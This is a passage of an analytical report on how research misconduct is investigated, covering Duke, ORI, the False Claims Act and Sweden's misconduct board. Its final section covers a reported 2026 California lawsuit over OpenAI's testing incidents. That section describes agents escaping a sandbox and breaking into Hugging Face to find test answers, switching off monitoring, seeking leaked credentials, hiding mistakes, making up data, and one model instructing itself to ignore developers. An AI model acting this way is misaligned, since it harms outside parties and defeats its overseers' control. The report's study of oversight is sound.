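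In November 2010 Duke ended the trials and Potti resigned. Coombes was unsure whether the system had worked, because only a "scientifically irrelevant issue" had drawn enough attention to the science. The NCI had asked for the raw data more than two weeks before the CV story, so the false data might have come out anyway. But the trials were still running when the story appeared, and it stopped them within a week.

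Five years later, in November 2015, the federal Office of Research Integrity announced its finding that Potti had included false data in six grant applications and nine papers, all nine since retracted (Grens, *Oncologist Found Guilty of Misconduct*). Potti neither admitted nor denied this. He agreed to work under supervision for five years if he returned to research funded by the Public Health Service, but said he did not intend to return. Joyce Shoffner, a patient in one of the trials, called the outcome "a slap in the face" in The Cancer Letter's *ORI’s Deal with Potti Doesn’t Address The Role Duke Deans Played* (2015). Duke had settled the last of the patients' lawsuits that spring.

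Coombes argued in 2012 that the decision to continue the trials should not depend on whether Potti had committed misconduct. Honest errors could have exposed patients to the same danger, and misconduct investigations are too slow to stop a trial in progress, as the five-year wait for a finding suggests. Universities had procedures for investigating misconduct, but they did not know what to do when a credible outsider said only that the science was wrong.

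### The Institute of Medicine's recommendations

In July 2010 Duke and the NCI asked the Institute of Medicine how scientists should develop such tests. The institute's committee covered all "omics" research, which measures large sets of genes, proteins or other molecules. These studies usually have far more measurements than patients, so a computer can easily find a pattern that fits the original samples by chance and fails on new ones.

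The committee's 2012 report recommends three safeguards before a test guides anyone's treatment:

- Release of data and code. Researchers should put the data in a database that someone else manages and make the code and every step of the calculation available. A company may give its code to the FDA instead when it seeks approval.
- A locked-down test. Researchers should write down the full procedure, including the score that separates one treatment from another, and then stop changing it. The Duke team had used different cut-offs for breast and ovarian tumours, so it had not been testing one fixed procedure.
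- Independent confirmation. The locked test should work on samples that played no part in building it. If possible, the people running it should not know how the patients fared until they have recorded its predictions.

The Institute of Medicine also recommended that universities appoint an official to respond to serious scientific criticism, and consider handing an investigation to an outside body when they have a conflict of interest. It said journals should have clear procedures for handling reports of errors, and federal funders should be able to investigate the research they pay for after asking the university to do so.

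The committee believed that its recommendations would have prevented the problems at Duke. Coombes was more sceptical about the first safeguard, public data and code, which he thought would have helped people find the errors sooner but would not have prevented them. He was probably right, because anyone who ran Duke's code on its false outcomes would have got the published result. The strongest protection is independent confirmation with data from the original source, which Perez had asked for.

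The recommendations were not binding, but funders have since adopted parts of them. According to Baggerly, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has required plans for managing and sharing data since 2023. For an AI developer, independent confirmation would mean letting outsiders test the same model with prompts the developer has never seen.

### Joseph Thomas and the False Claims Act

The second case began in 2013, when Duke fired Erin Potts-Kant, a technician in a laboratory that studied mouse lungs, for embezzlement and then discovered that she had also falsified data, according to Government Executive (2019). She later pleaded guilty to embezzling more than $25,000.

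Joseph Thomas, a research analyst in the same division, sued Duke under the False Claims Act. He alleged that the university had used her results to win and keep federal grants, and that the laboratory's directors had not told the government when they learned of the fraud. The Act's *qui tam* provisions let a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money and keep part of what the government recovers.

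The whistleblower files the complaint and the evidence in secret, so that the Justice Department can investigate before the defendant knows about the suit. The department can then take over the case or leave the whistleblower to pursue it. A defendant who loses must pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The whistleblower usually receives 15 to 25% of the recovery if the department takes over the case and 25 to 30% if it does not.

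The Act covers people who deliberately or recklessly ignore the truth, so the plaintiff does not have to prove that anyone intended to defraud. A university can therefore be liable if it passes on an employee's false data after clear warnings.

The government did not take over Thomas's suit. He claimed that the fabricated data affected up to $200 million in grants, according to KFF Health News' *Duke University To Pay $112.5M Over Allegations That Researchers Submitted False Data*. Times Higher Education's *Duke to pay $113 million in record research fraud case* reports that Duke could have had to pay up to $600 million, which is triple damages on the $200 million.

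Duke settled in March 2019 for $112.5 million. The Justice Department's *Duke University Agrees to Pay U.S. $112.5 Million* describes allegations about 30 grants from the NIH and the EPA between 2006 and 2018. That period ends five years after the technician was dismissed. Thomas received $33.75 million, or 30% of the settlement. The settlement did not determine liability, but Duke's president, Vincent Price, admitted that people who knew of possible wrongdoing had failed to report it, according to WJCT's *Duke Whistleblower Gets More Than $33 Million In Research Fraud Settlement*.

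### Whether rewards bring out evidence or weak suits

One argument for rewarding whistleblowers is that reporting misconduct can damage their careers. Perez lost several publications and a year, and his warning changed nothing. The prospect of a reward gave Thomas a reason to keep going for years after the government declined to take his case, and let him offer lawyers a share of any recovery. A 2010 study by the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales of 216 alleged corporate frauds suggests that rewards matter. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where *qui tam* suits are common because the government pays so many of the bills, but only 14% in industries where such suits were not available. The sample was small and health care differs in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

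Critics reply that the prospect of millions of dollars attracts people with weak evidence and gives insiders a reason to go to court before telling their employer. The Justice Department has taken over only about a fifth to a quarter of *qui tam* suits, and those have produced roughly nine-tenths of the money recovered. Most of the others recover nothing, but the defendants still have to pay lawyers. Thomas's case shows that a suit can be strong even if the government declines to take it over. The department has limited staff and may leave a good case to a capable private lawyer.

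On balance, these figures support rewards combined with a strict filter. The Act already has such a filter: a whistleblower whose suit fails gets nothing and may have to pay the defendant's costs if the suit was frivolous. A greater weakness is that the reward depends on how much money the government lost. An insider who can prove a dangerous deception that cost the government little has much less to gain than one who reports a harmless but expensive one.

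Outsiders can use the law too. In December 2025 the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston agreed to pay $15 million over manipulated images in research linked to federal grants. Sholto David, a biologist in Wales who had spotted problems in its papers, received about $2.6 million. Baggerly and Coombes did similar work on a larger scale, and their published account mentions no reward.

### Companies that sell to the government

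The Act also applies to companies that have never received a federal grant. Congress passed it in 1863 because suppliers were cheating the Union army, and it covers false statements made to obtain payment under a contract. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million to settle a suit brought by a former manager, which alleged that it had sold federal agencies machines with weak cybersecurity and misrepresented how secure they were. Illumina denied the allegations.

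An AI developer that sold a model to a federal agency could face the same kind of claim. The plaintiff would have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement about the model's safety, and that the statement mattered to the government's decision to pay. The second point would be easiest to prove if the contract required certain test results or safeguards. It would be much harder to prove if the false statement appeared only in a public system card that the agency's buyers had never read, or if the agency knew about the problem and kept paying.

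The amount a whistleblower could help recover also depends on the contract price. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1. Tripling that sum would still yield almost nothing, so a whistleblower would have to rely on the penalties for individual false claims or on a larger contract. If a developer sold only to the public and to private companies, the Act would not cover a misstated safety result, because the developer would have made no claim on federal money.

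## Who investigates: the American office and the Swedish board

The United States, like South Korea, leaves the first investigation of a researcher to the researcher's employer. Sweden did the same until 2020, when it gave the job to a national board. In the best-known American case, officials spent years accusing an immunologist of fraud they could not prove. In the best-known Swedish case, a medical university cleared a surgeon even though the outside expert it appointed had found misconduct.

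### The case against Thereza Imanishi-Kari

The Baltimore case is named after the Nobel laureate David Baltimore, but the charges were against his co-author Thereza Imanishi-Kari. Their 1986 paper in *Cell* reported that inserting a gene into mice changed the antibodies the animals made from their own genes. Margot O'Toole had joined Imanishi-Kari's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a year to extend the work. In May 1986, she found 17 pages of data in a notebook that another researcher had left behind, and they seemed inconsistent with the paper.

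At first, O'Toole did not think this was fraud. She took the pages to scientists she knew at Tufts University. Two of them questioned Imanishi-Kari and were satisfied with her answers. An MIT professor then heard both sides and decided that this was a disagreement scientists would normally settle with more work. Three scientists reviewed the raw data for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which concluded in January 1989 that the paper needed corrections but there was no evidence of fraud.

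Congress kept the case going through a House subcommittee chaired by John Dingell, which held hearings in 1988, 1989 and 1990. The subcommittee also asked the Secret Service, whose document examiners usually worked on things like counterfeit money, to test the notebooks. The NIH reopened its investigation in May 1989. Federal prosecutors in Maryland declined to bring charges, but in October 1994 the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), the health department's misconduct office, accused Imanishi-Kari of deliberately fabricating and falsifying data. The department proposed to bar her from federal grants for ten years.

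Imanishi-Kari appealed, and a panel of two members of the department's appeals board and an independent virologist heard the case. The panel held a six-week hearing in 1995 and examined more than 70 original notebooks. On 21 June 1996 it ruled that ORI had not proved any of its charges. Ehrlich put the number of charges at 19 in *Imanishi-Kari's Appeal*, a letter to *The Scientist* about the outcome.

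The Departmental Appeals Board's decision, *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582 (1996)*, explains why the forensic evidence failed. The Secret Service had examined the inks, paper and printed counter tapes in one notebook to work out when Imanishi-Kari had made each page. The examiners assumed that she had added pages as she did the experiments, as in a diary. In fact she had organised loose data over several months and put the notebook together much later, so a page out of sequence meant little. The examiners also compared her pages with other scientists' notebooks, which did not establish what was normal for hers.

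The statistical evidence had a similar weakness. ORI's experts argued that some of the numbers did not vary as real data should, but their calculations assumed conditions that probably did not hold in these experiments. One of ORI's two statisticians testified that he would not conclude from the statistics alone that anyone had fabricated data. None of the numbers the experts analysed had appeared in the paper.

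The panel also found no convincing motive. Many of the suspect pages contained odd or conflicting results that did not help the paper's argument. The panel thought it illogical for someone to leave flaws in her central data and then invent equally flawed data on minor points.

The panel was not persuaded that the data were fabricated at all, so an earlier explanation, that the case failed because ORI could not show intent, is incomplete. The panel did criticise Imanishi-Kari's record-keeping. It also called the paper "rife with errors of all sorts" and blamed all the main participants for them, including those who had read the draft.

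### What an unprovable accusation costs

The dispute lasted ten years. Imanishi-Kari could not cross-examine the witnesses against her until the 1995 hearing, nine years after O'Toole's complaint. By then Baltimore had resigned as president of Rockefeller University, largely because of the dispute. O'Toole had struggled for years to find work in science, even though the paper did contain errors that needed correction.

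The delay also made the truth harder to establish. The statistical objections arose only in 1990, more than five years after the experiments. ORI argued that Imanishi-Kari could have told the panel exactly what she had done, and treated her inability to explain every anomaly as evasion. The panel replied that an innocent person might not remember which printer she had used or when someone had changed its ribbon.

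Repeating the disputed experiments would have been a cheaper test. Imanishi-Kari had offered to let sceptics do this in her laboratory, and the panel knew of nobody who had accepted. Repeating them successfully would not have proved that the original data were genuine, but the attempt would have shown other scientists whether they could rely on the finding. Most of them cared more about that than about the age of the ink.

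ORI had already lost another prominent appeal, in the case of the AIDS researcher Mikulas Popovic. According to BioWorld, ORI complained that the appeals board demanded proof that a scientist had intended to falsify data and that the false data had changed the conclusions. ORI preferred a "should have known" standard, which would have covered gross negligence. The board answered that ORI had failed to meet even its own standard. These defeats were unusual. In its annual report for 1996, ORI counted 74 findings of misconduct since 1992, of which 68 had become final.

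### How the Office of Research Integrity works

*The Beginning*, ORI's own history, starts in 1981, when Representative Al Gore held the first congressional hearing on research misconduct. About twelve cases had become public since 1974. In 1985 Congress told institutions that received Public Health Service money to set up procedures for handling reports of scientific fraud. The NIH opened a misconduct office in March 1989 under pressure from Dingell's inquiries, but the agency was then judging research it had paid for. The government merged that office with another in 1992 to form ORI, and in 1993 Congress made it an independent entity within the health department.

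In October 1999 the department confirmed that universities and other research institutions had the main responsibility for responding to allegations. It also decided that if the federal government needed to gather facts itself, the department's inspector general would do so. ORI, which had accused Imanishi-Kari, was to concentrate on education and on reviewing the institutions' investigations.

Today a university investigates, decides and sends ORI its record. ORI's scientists check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and they can help the university secure records or analyse images. If ORI agrees there was misconduct, it can make its own federal finding. The researcher may then have to work under supervision or lose access to federal grants. ORI also has leverage over institutions, because they cannot receive Public Health Service research funding without an active assurance that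 they will follow the misconduct rules. It keeps more than 6,000 of these.

The "more likely than not" standard, which lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence, is much lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, which makes ORI's failure against Imanishi-Kari more striking. The panel complained that ORI had brought too much ambiguous evidence and too little that could decide the question.

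### The rule that applies from 2026

The US Department of Health and Human Services revised its research misconduct rules after receiving 199 relevant public comments, mostly from institutions. The revised rules, *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), took full effect on 1 January 2026. They give institutions 90 days instead of 60 for the preliminary inquiry and require them to document their reasons for closing a case at the first assessment. Institutions can add a suspect to an investigation already under way without starting a new inquiry.

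The rules normally exclude conduct more than six years old, unless the researcher has continued to use the disputed work. ORI had wanted the final say on when that exception applies, but left it to the institutions after they objected.

Appeals have changed more. The panel in Imanishi-Kari's case heard witnesses, considered the evidence afresh and did not have to give ORI's conclusions any weight. Now an administrative law judge reviews the written record. The department proposed a limited hearing when there was a genuine dispute about the facts, then dropped the idea after a commenter argued that the earlier stages gave the accused enough protection.

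Written appeals should be faster, which helps innocent researchers too. But the weaknesses in the evidence against Imanishi-Kari became clear when the experts had to answer questions about their assumptions. A judge who reads only the record relies on the university to have tested the evidence properly. The new rule requires transcripts of interviews during the full investigation, which should help, but the judge will see answers only to the questions the interviewers asked.

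The rule also gives institutions more freedom to decide what they keep confidential. In *ORI Makes First Misconduct Finding Since October; Concerns Agency Is 'Slowing Down'*, Defino quotes Paul Thaler, a lawyer who objected that institutions can now disclose an allegation before reaching a finding, which could damage a researcher who is later cleared. The department kept an older requirement that institutions make reasonable efforts, on request, to restore the reputation of someone who is not found guilty, though such efforts might not achieve much after ten years of newspaper coverage.

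### Two federal findings in a year

ORI is small for the amount of research it oversees. Retraction Watch (2025) found that the division that reviews investigations was down to six scientists in February 2025, and that its acting director was no longer on the staff list. In March, ORI had about two dozen employees in total. The department later removed the staff page from its website, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many people work there now.

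In 2025 the office published two findings of misconduct, compared with an average of about ten a year. Retraction Watch's *ORI has released just two misconduct findings this year* (2025) describes this as the lowest number since at least 2006. ORI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows that the office was still active. It closed 177 matters that year, up from 119 in 2024, received 446 allegations and opened 147 cases.

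The closures explain the difference. In 50 matters, the institution stopped before a full investigation and ORI agreed. In 43, ORI accepted the institution's conclusion that there had been no misconduct. In another 82, the institution had found misconduct but ORI declined to pursue the case, because it thought either that a separate federal finding was unwarranted or that the institution's own measures were sufficient. ORI's *Annual Report CY 2024* (2025) lists 43 such cases and six federal findings.

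The number of cases ORI declined to pursue almost doubled in the year it lost staff. ORI does not attribute the increase to staffing, and some institutions may have presented cases that were too weak for a federal finding. Either way, ORI's two findings are a poor measure of how much misconduct American institutions detected. In 2023, ORI proposed a rule that would have let it publish notices about institutional cases that did not lead to a federal finding. It dropped the proposal after many commenters objected that this would breach confidentiality and exceed its powers. Readers often can't learn from ORI who was involved in those 82 cases or which papers were affected.

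Contested cases can still take many years. In May 2025 a judge upheld a 15-year ban on a former Rice University scientist, more than a decade after the accusation, according to Retraction Watch's *ORI sanction and news coverage prompts sleuthing, retraction*. ORI had made its findings in 2022, and the ban began in March 2026.

### Dong-Pyou Han goes to prison

ORI can't send anyone to prison, and criminal prosecutions for falsified research are rare. Dong-Pyou Han worked in an Iowa State University laboratory that was developing an HIV vaccine. The team injected rabbits with the vaccine and tested whether the rabbits' blood could block the virus. Han added human antibodies to the blood samples, which made the vaccine appear to work. The NIH gave the project millions of dollars.

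The altered samples produced genuine readings, as the duplicate tubes in Hwang's laboratory had. Another laboratory exposed the fraud in 2013 by finding human antibodies in what was supposed to be rabbit blood. Han confessed and resigned, and ORI barred him from federal funding for three years. Senator Charles Grassley objected that the ban was too lenient, and federal prosecutors took up the case.

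Prosecutors charged Han with making false statements to the government in grant applications and progress reports. He pleaded guilty to two counts, and in July 2015 a judge sentenced him to 57 months in prison and ordered him to repay $7.2 million. In an earlier case the biologist Luk Van Parijs, whom MIT had dismissed for fabricating data, admitted one false statement in a grant application. He received six months of home detention in 2011 and had to pay MIT $61,117.

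Both men had confessed, which made the criminal standard of proof easier to meet. Their crime was lying to a federal agency, not publishing a false result. Prosecutors would have had a much harder case if Han had misled only a journal or a private investor, although other laws might have applied.

### Paolo Macchiarini at the Karolinska Institute

The Karolinska Institute is a medical university in Stockholm whose professors choose the winners of the Nobel Prize in medicine. In 2010 it recruited Paolo Macchiarini, an Italian surgeon who wanted to replace diseased windpipes. At the neighbouring Karolinska University Hospital, he implanted plastic tubes coated with stem cells from the patients' own bone marrow. The cells were supposed to turn the tubes into living tissue.

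Macchiarini operated on three people there in 2011 and 2012. In November 2011 he and his colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that the first patient had had no major complications and was free of symptoms after five months. That patient died in January 2014. The second had died within four months of his operation, and the third needed constant surgery until her death in 2017. Macchiarini also performed similar operations in Russia and the United States.

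No ethics committee had approved the Stockholm operations as research. Macchiarini's defenders described them as emergency treatment for people who had no other option. This argument might have justified one operation, but it does not explain why he presented the results to other surgeons as evidence that the method worked.

Four doctors at the hospital, Karl-Henrik Grinnemo, Matthias Corbascio, Thomas Fux and Oscar Simonson, had looked after the patients. In 2014 they compared the published papers with the medical records and complained to the institute that the papers described the patients as much healthier than they were. The institute asked Bengt Gerdin, a retired professor of surgery from Uppsala University, to investigate. In May 2015 he concluded that Macchiarini had committed misconduct.

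The institute's vice-chancellor, Anders Hamsten, had the power to decide the case. After Gerdin reported, Macchiarini and his co-authors sent in further material, and in August 2015 Hamsten ruled that the work had shortcomings but involved no misconduct. The institute later extended Macchiarini's contract. Gerdin had no power to appeal the ruling or enforce his conclusion.

In January 2016 Swedish public television broadcast *Experimenten*, a documentary series by Bosse Lindquist that showed what had happened to the patients. The same month, a *Vanity Fair* article questioned Macchiarini's CV. Hamsten resigned in February, the institute dismissed Macchiarini in March, and the government replaced the institute's board that autumn. Gerdin's report had contained most of the essential evidence eight months before the broadcast. As in South Korea, an internal complaint had failed, and action followed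 only after television coverage.

Prosecutors dropped their first investigation into the injuries to the three patients in 2017, reopened it a year later and eventually charged Macchiarini with aggravated assault. A district court convicted him in 2022 of causing bodily injury to one patient and gave him a suspended sentence. In June 2023 an appeal court convicted him of aggravated assault on all three and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. Sweden's Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal.

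### Why the institute also blamed a whistleblower

In June 2018 the Karolinska Institute, under a new vice-chancellor, reversed its earlier decision and held seven researchers responsible for misconduct. One of them, Grinnemo, had helped to expose the misconduct. He had also helped care for the first patient and was an author of the *Lancet* paper.

The institute reasoned that authors are responsible for what they sign, even if they later report that it is false. This reasoning has some merit, because if reporting gave complete immunity, an author who expected trouble could accuse the others first. The rule also addresses co-authors who vouch for data they have not checked, as Hwang's co-author Gerald Schatten did.

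But the people best placed to expose a false result have often worked on it, and many will have put their names to it. If they expect the same verdict as the person who misled them, their safest choice is to say nothing. Investigators could treat prompt disclosure as a strong reason for leniency, and publish that policy in advance. An employee at an AI company who has signed a system card and later doubts one of its figures would face a similar choice.

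### Sweden's national board

Until 2020 Swedish institutions investigated their own researchers without a common definition of misconduct. The government decided that institutions handled cases too differently, and that their interest in protecting their reputations conflicted with judging impartially. It created the National Board for Assessment of Research Misconduct (Npof). *Country Report Sweden*, published by the European Network of Research Integrity Offices (ENRIO), describes the change as an attempt to maintain confidence in Swedish research.

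The government appoints the board's members for four years. They are senior researchers from different fields, and the chair must be a current or former judge because the decisions resemble court rulings. The board meets about ten times a year.

Institutions have to send Npof any case in which misconduct "may be suspected", a threshold that the board's annual report, *Årlig rapport 2024* (2025), calls very low. Anyone else can write to the board. Npof's *Reporting suspected research misconduct* explains that this is partly a check on institutions that might otherwise bury a complaint. The board can also take up a case on its own initiative. Under these rules Hamsten would have had to hand over the Macchiarini case, and the four doctors could have gone to the board if he had not.

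According to Lund University's *Misconduct in research*, Swedish law defines misconduct as "a serious deviation from good research practice" through fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, committed intentionally or by gross negligence. ORI had wanted to cover gross negligence in the 1990s. The American rule instead uses "recklessly", which is close to gross negligence but requires indifference to a known risk. The Swedish board generally can't consider events more than ten years old.

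The board decides only whether there was misconduct. The employer chooses the penalty, informs journals and funders, and must report its actions to the board within six months of a final decision. These duties to inform and report also apply when the board finds serious fabrication, falsification or plagiarism but clears the researcher because it can't show intent or gross negligence, as happened in five cases in 2024. Requiring this even without a misconduct finding is a sensible answer to a problem at Duke, where correcting unreliable science got mixed up with deciding who was to blame.

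### The board's record and its critics

The Swedish government expected the board to receive about 15 cases a year. It received 46 in 2020, according to *More found guilty of research misconduct* (2023), an article in Universitetsläraren, a magazine for university staff. By 2024 the number had fallen to 32. Institutions referred 13 of these and individuals reported 19. About half concerned medicine and health.

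| Year | Misconduct | Cleared | Outside the law's scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | 10 | 11 |
| 2021 | 2 | 23 | 7 |
| 2022 | 7 | 23 | 10 |
| 2023 | 9 | 23 | 14 |
| 2024 | 11 | 16 | 15 |

Npof reports finding misconduct in 33 of the 128 cases it judged on their merits, about a quarter. Findings have become more common, but there are too few cases to tell whether misconduct is increasing or institutions are now referring stronger cases. Of the eleven findings in 2024, eight involved falsification or fabrication and three involved plagiarism.

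In March 2022 the Karolinska Institute used the new system to refer a case involving 20 researchers. Npof's *Decision regarding research misconduct* (2024) found four of them guilty and cleared the other 16. This is at least some evidence that institutions will hand over difficult cases, though they can't easily refuse when a complainant can go to the board directly.

One complaint is that the board is slow. Thomas Bull, its first chair, conceded this in the annual report and blamed a shortage of outside experts. Their work takes time, earns little credit and can create conflict with colleagues in a small country. Sometimes the board could not find anyone suitable in Sweden or nearby countries. Bull responded by relying more on the board's own members, and new appointments in 2024 strengthened its expertise in medicine, biology and chemistry. He also acknowledged that most people who wait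 for a decision are eventually cleared, and that the delay is hard on them.

Appeals take more time. In April 2024 the board found that a professor at Halmstad University had deliberately plagiarised a student's report. He appealed at three levels. The decision became final only in 2025, when the university asked a separate government board to decide whether it could dismiss him (Halmstad University, *Misconduct in research is handed over to the Government Disciplinary Board*, 2025).

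A second criticism is that the board's remit is too narrow. In five years it rejected 57 cases because the law did not cover them. Pesquisa FAPESP's *A review of misconduct in Sweden* reports that several of the early rejected cases were disputes between doctoral students and their supervisors. Board member Margaretha Fahlgren regarded these as working-environment issues. Her view is reasonable, because a misconduct board is not equipped to resolve workplace conflicts. But universities still judge lesser breaches of good practice themselves. In 2024 they received 65 reports of such breaches and confirmed ten, including some in data handling.

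The right of appeal is also one-sided. A researcher whom the board finds guilty can appeal to the administrative courts, but the courts have consistently ruled that the complainant can't. Of the 39 appeals up to the end of 2024, the courts rejected 20 because they came from complainants. They considered twelve on their merits and agreed with the board in eight. In the other four, they cleared some or all of the researchers the board had found guilty, and in some of these cases they found other researchers guilty.

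The state can defend this difference because only the accused stands to lose a job or a reputation, and Imanishi-Kari's case shows why that person needs a real appeal. But if the board wrongly cleared someone like Macchiarini, the doctors who had complained could not appeal to a court. They would have to persuade the board to look again or go to the press, as Macchiarini's accusers did.

Finally, the consequences are often mild. Institutions most often respond to a decision with training or information, and measures against individual employees are uncommon. Npof can't change this, because employers decide the penalties. That arrangement respects employment law, but it also returns some power to the institution whose conflict of interest the reform was supposed to remove.

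### What makes an investigator independent

Gerdin worked for another university and had no stake in Macchiarini's success. He was an outsider, but the Karolinska Institute had appointed him and its vice-chancellor could overrule him. Whether an investigator is independent depends less on who employs them than on who controls the main steps of the investigation:

| Question | United States | Sweden |
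|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the investigators? | The institution, with ORI reviewing the result | The government |
| Who pays? | The institution for its investigation, the NIH for ORI | The state |
| Who can compel records? | The institution, and the inspector general by subpoena | The board |
| Who publishes? | ORI for federal findings; otherwise mainly the institution | The board, including summaries of cases in which it cleared people |

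Who appoints the investigator matters because an institution can choose someone sympathetic or, as Duke did, ask independent reviewers the wrong question. Government appointment avoids this but creates a different risk. The congressional subcommittee that pursued the Baltimore case was independent of MIT, yet it put political pressure on the investigators and called in document examiners who did not know how the laboratory kept its records. An independent investigator still needs expertise and an appeal body that can correct mistakes.

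Who funds an oversight office can matter even if the funder gives it no orders. The NIH pays for ORI, which oversees NIH-funded research. HHS's *FY 2027 Budget in Brief* would also move ORI into the same unit as the appeals board that has heard its cases. An accused researcher might reasonably worry if one official managed both, although they already belong to one department and the move would not by itself give ORI control of the board's judges. A fixed budget and separate management would be a better safeguard than the word "independent" in the law that created ORI.

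The power to obtain records is probably the most important of the four. Gerdin's case was strong because he could compare the papers with the medical records. O'Toole's 17 pages were enough to raise a question but not to answer it. An investigator who has to ask the suspect's employer for evidence can examine only what the employer has kept and will hand over, and may not know what is missing.

Who controls publication determines what happens when an institution dislikes an investigator's findings. If Gerdin had had the right to publish his full conclusions in May 2015, Hamsten could still have disagreed, but he would have had to explain why to everyone who had read them. Because early publication can harm innocent people, an investigator should normally hear the accused first and leave out names the public does not need, but neither precaution requires giving the institution a veto.

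Neither the American rule nor the Swedish law would cover an ordinary AI developer. The Swedish law applies to public bodies and private education providers, but not to companies in general. A developer can hire outside reviewers, but they will be in Gerdin's position unless the developer also gives them its records and the right to publish a verdict it dislikes.

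## OpenAI's loss-of-control incidents and California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had misled the public about how safely it develops and tests its models. Unlike reviewers hired by a company, an attorney general can demand documents and ask a judge to order changes, though he can't make a finding of research misconduct. The allegations are unproved, and OpenAI says it has been transparent about the incidents behind them.

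### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks by running them as agents, programs that use a model and other tools to work on a task with little human direction. Some of the agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face.

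Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the incident involved about 700 agents over roughly two and a half days. The agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face, which concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

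According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. Its staff had already noticed a problem on their own systems. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article that draws on OpenAI's reports, says that an internal service the agents had misused failed on 4 July and that OpenAI began a security response the next day. Both accounts can be true, since staff could have investigated the failure without knowing that agents had attacked another company. What staff found matters to the lawsuit because California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of an escape in the weeks before the attack.

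### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

The main steps in 2026 were:

- 21 July: OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).
- 18 August: In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company said that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the top level on its scale of cyber abilities. It had also paused some training for two weeks.
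- 26 August: OpenAI published a detailed report. It acknowledged that the models had compromised parts of its own research systems as well as those of Hugging Face.
- 16 September: OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a framework for reporting future ones.
- 30 September: Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, having announced an investigation earlier that month.
- Early October: OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring.
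- 16 November: California filed its complaint.

OpenAI had therefore published much of the damaging evidence before the state sued, though some of it came late. Fried and Sabin reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) that the earliest of the six incidents disclosed in September had happened the previous October. In these incidents, models uploaded files to public websites without permission, exchanged messages between training environments that should have been separate, and looked for other people's leaked credentials. Some hid their mistakes or made up data. One unreleased model wrote instructions into the summaries it used to keep track of its work, including instructions to ignore messages from developers.

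Under the new framework, any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment staff then decide whether it is ready for disclosure or needs a minor or a larger investigation. OpenAI aims to report ready cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which generally involve other organisations, take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the release of details. If staff disagree about whether to publish, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, makes the decision, according to 日本時事新聞. An employee who is overruled can also go to senior leadership.

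Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common disclosure standard. The deadlines are useful because outsiders can sometimes tell when the company has missed one. But OpenAI decides what counts as an incident and how thoroughly to investigate it. If it rejects an employee's report, the employee can appeal only to other people at OpenAI. In Sweden, by contrast, someone whose university dismisses a complaint can take it to the national misconduct board.

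### Public assurances and alleged facts

California's case about deception depends on the gap between what OpenAI told the public and what happened during testing. The complaint's introduction paraphrases the assurances:

| What OpenAI allegedly told the public | What California alleges |
|---|---|
| Staff kept experimental testing under strict control and constant oversight | OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources |
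| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face |
| Its test environments were strong enough to stop models from breaking out and causing damage | It used a flawed environment for models it knew to be dangerous |
| It applied appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed protections during training and experiments, and broke its own internal policies |

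The claim about the test environment is the easiest to support, because OpenAI admits that agents got out. That alone doesn't show that OpenAI's earlier description was misleading, since the company could have honestly believed that its containment was strong. The state's case would be much stronger if investigators found internal warnings from before July that the containment was weak.

Removing safeguards during a test can be good practice, because a model trained to refuse cyberattacks may score badly on a test of attacking skill and look less capable than it is. So California will need to show that OpenAI removed protections without strengthening the containment to match, or that its public statements hid that it tested models this way.

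The exact wording of OpenAI's promises will matter too. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development for a model that reached the Critical level. The main model behind the July attack was an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas the early evidence of Critical ability that OpenAI announced in August was about Astra. If OpenAI had not rated the July model as Critical, it could argue that this promise did not apply. Its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* mostly covers released models, and covers internal use only in some cases. But California alleges that OpenAI gave much broader assurances. It also alleges breaches of internal policies, which would be evidence of carelessness but would not have misled the public unless OpenAI had told people about those policies.

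The dispute over monitoring depends on which alerts the system raised before the attack, who saw them and how those people responded. Only OpenAI's unpublished logs and internal messages can show that.

### More than 80 incidents or 27

According to Xinhua's account of California's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If the two counts are comparable, at least 53 incidents went undisclosed, which would be strong evidence of omission.

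Xinhua doesn't say how either number was reached. "Lost control" is the state's description. OpenAI usually speaks of "misaligned" activity, which includes behaviour most people would not call a loss of control, such as a model inventing earnings figures. If the public total includes such cases and the private total does not, the gap is larger than it looks. The gap is less serious if the private total includes minor or quickly contained events that OpenAI never promised to publish.

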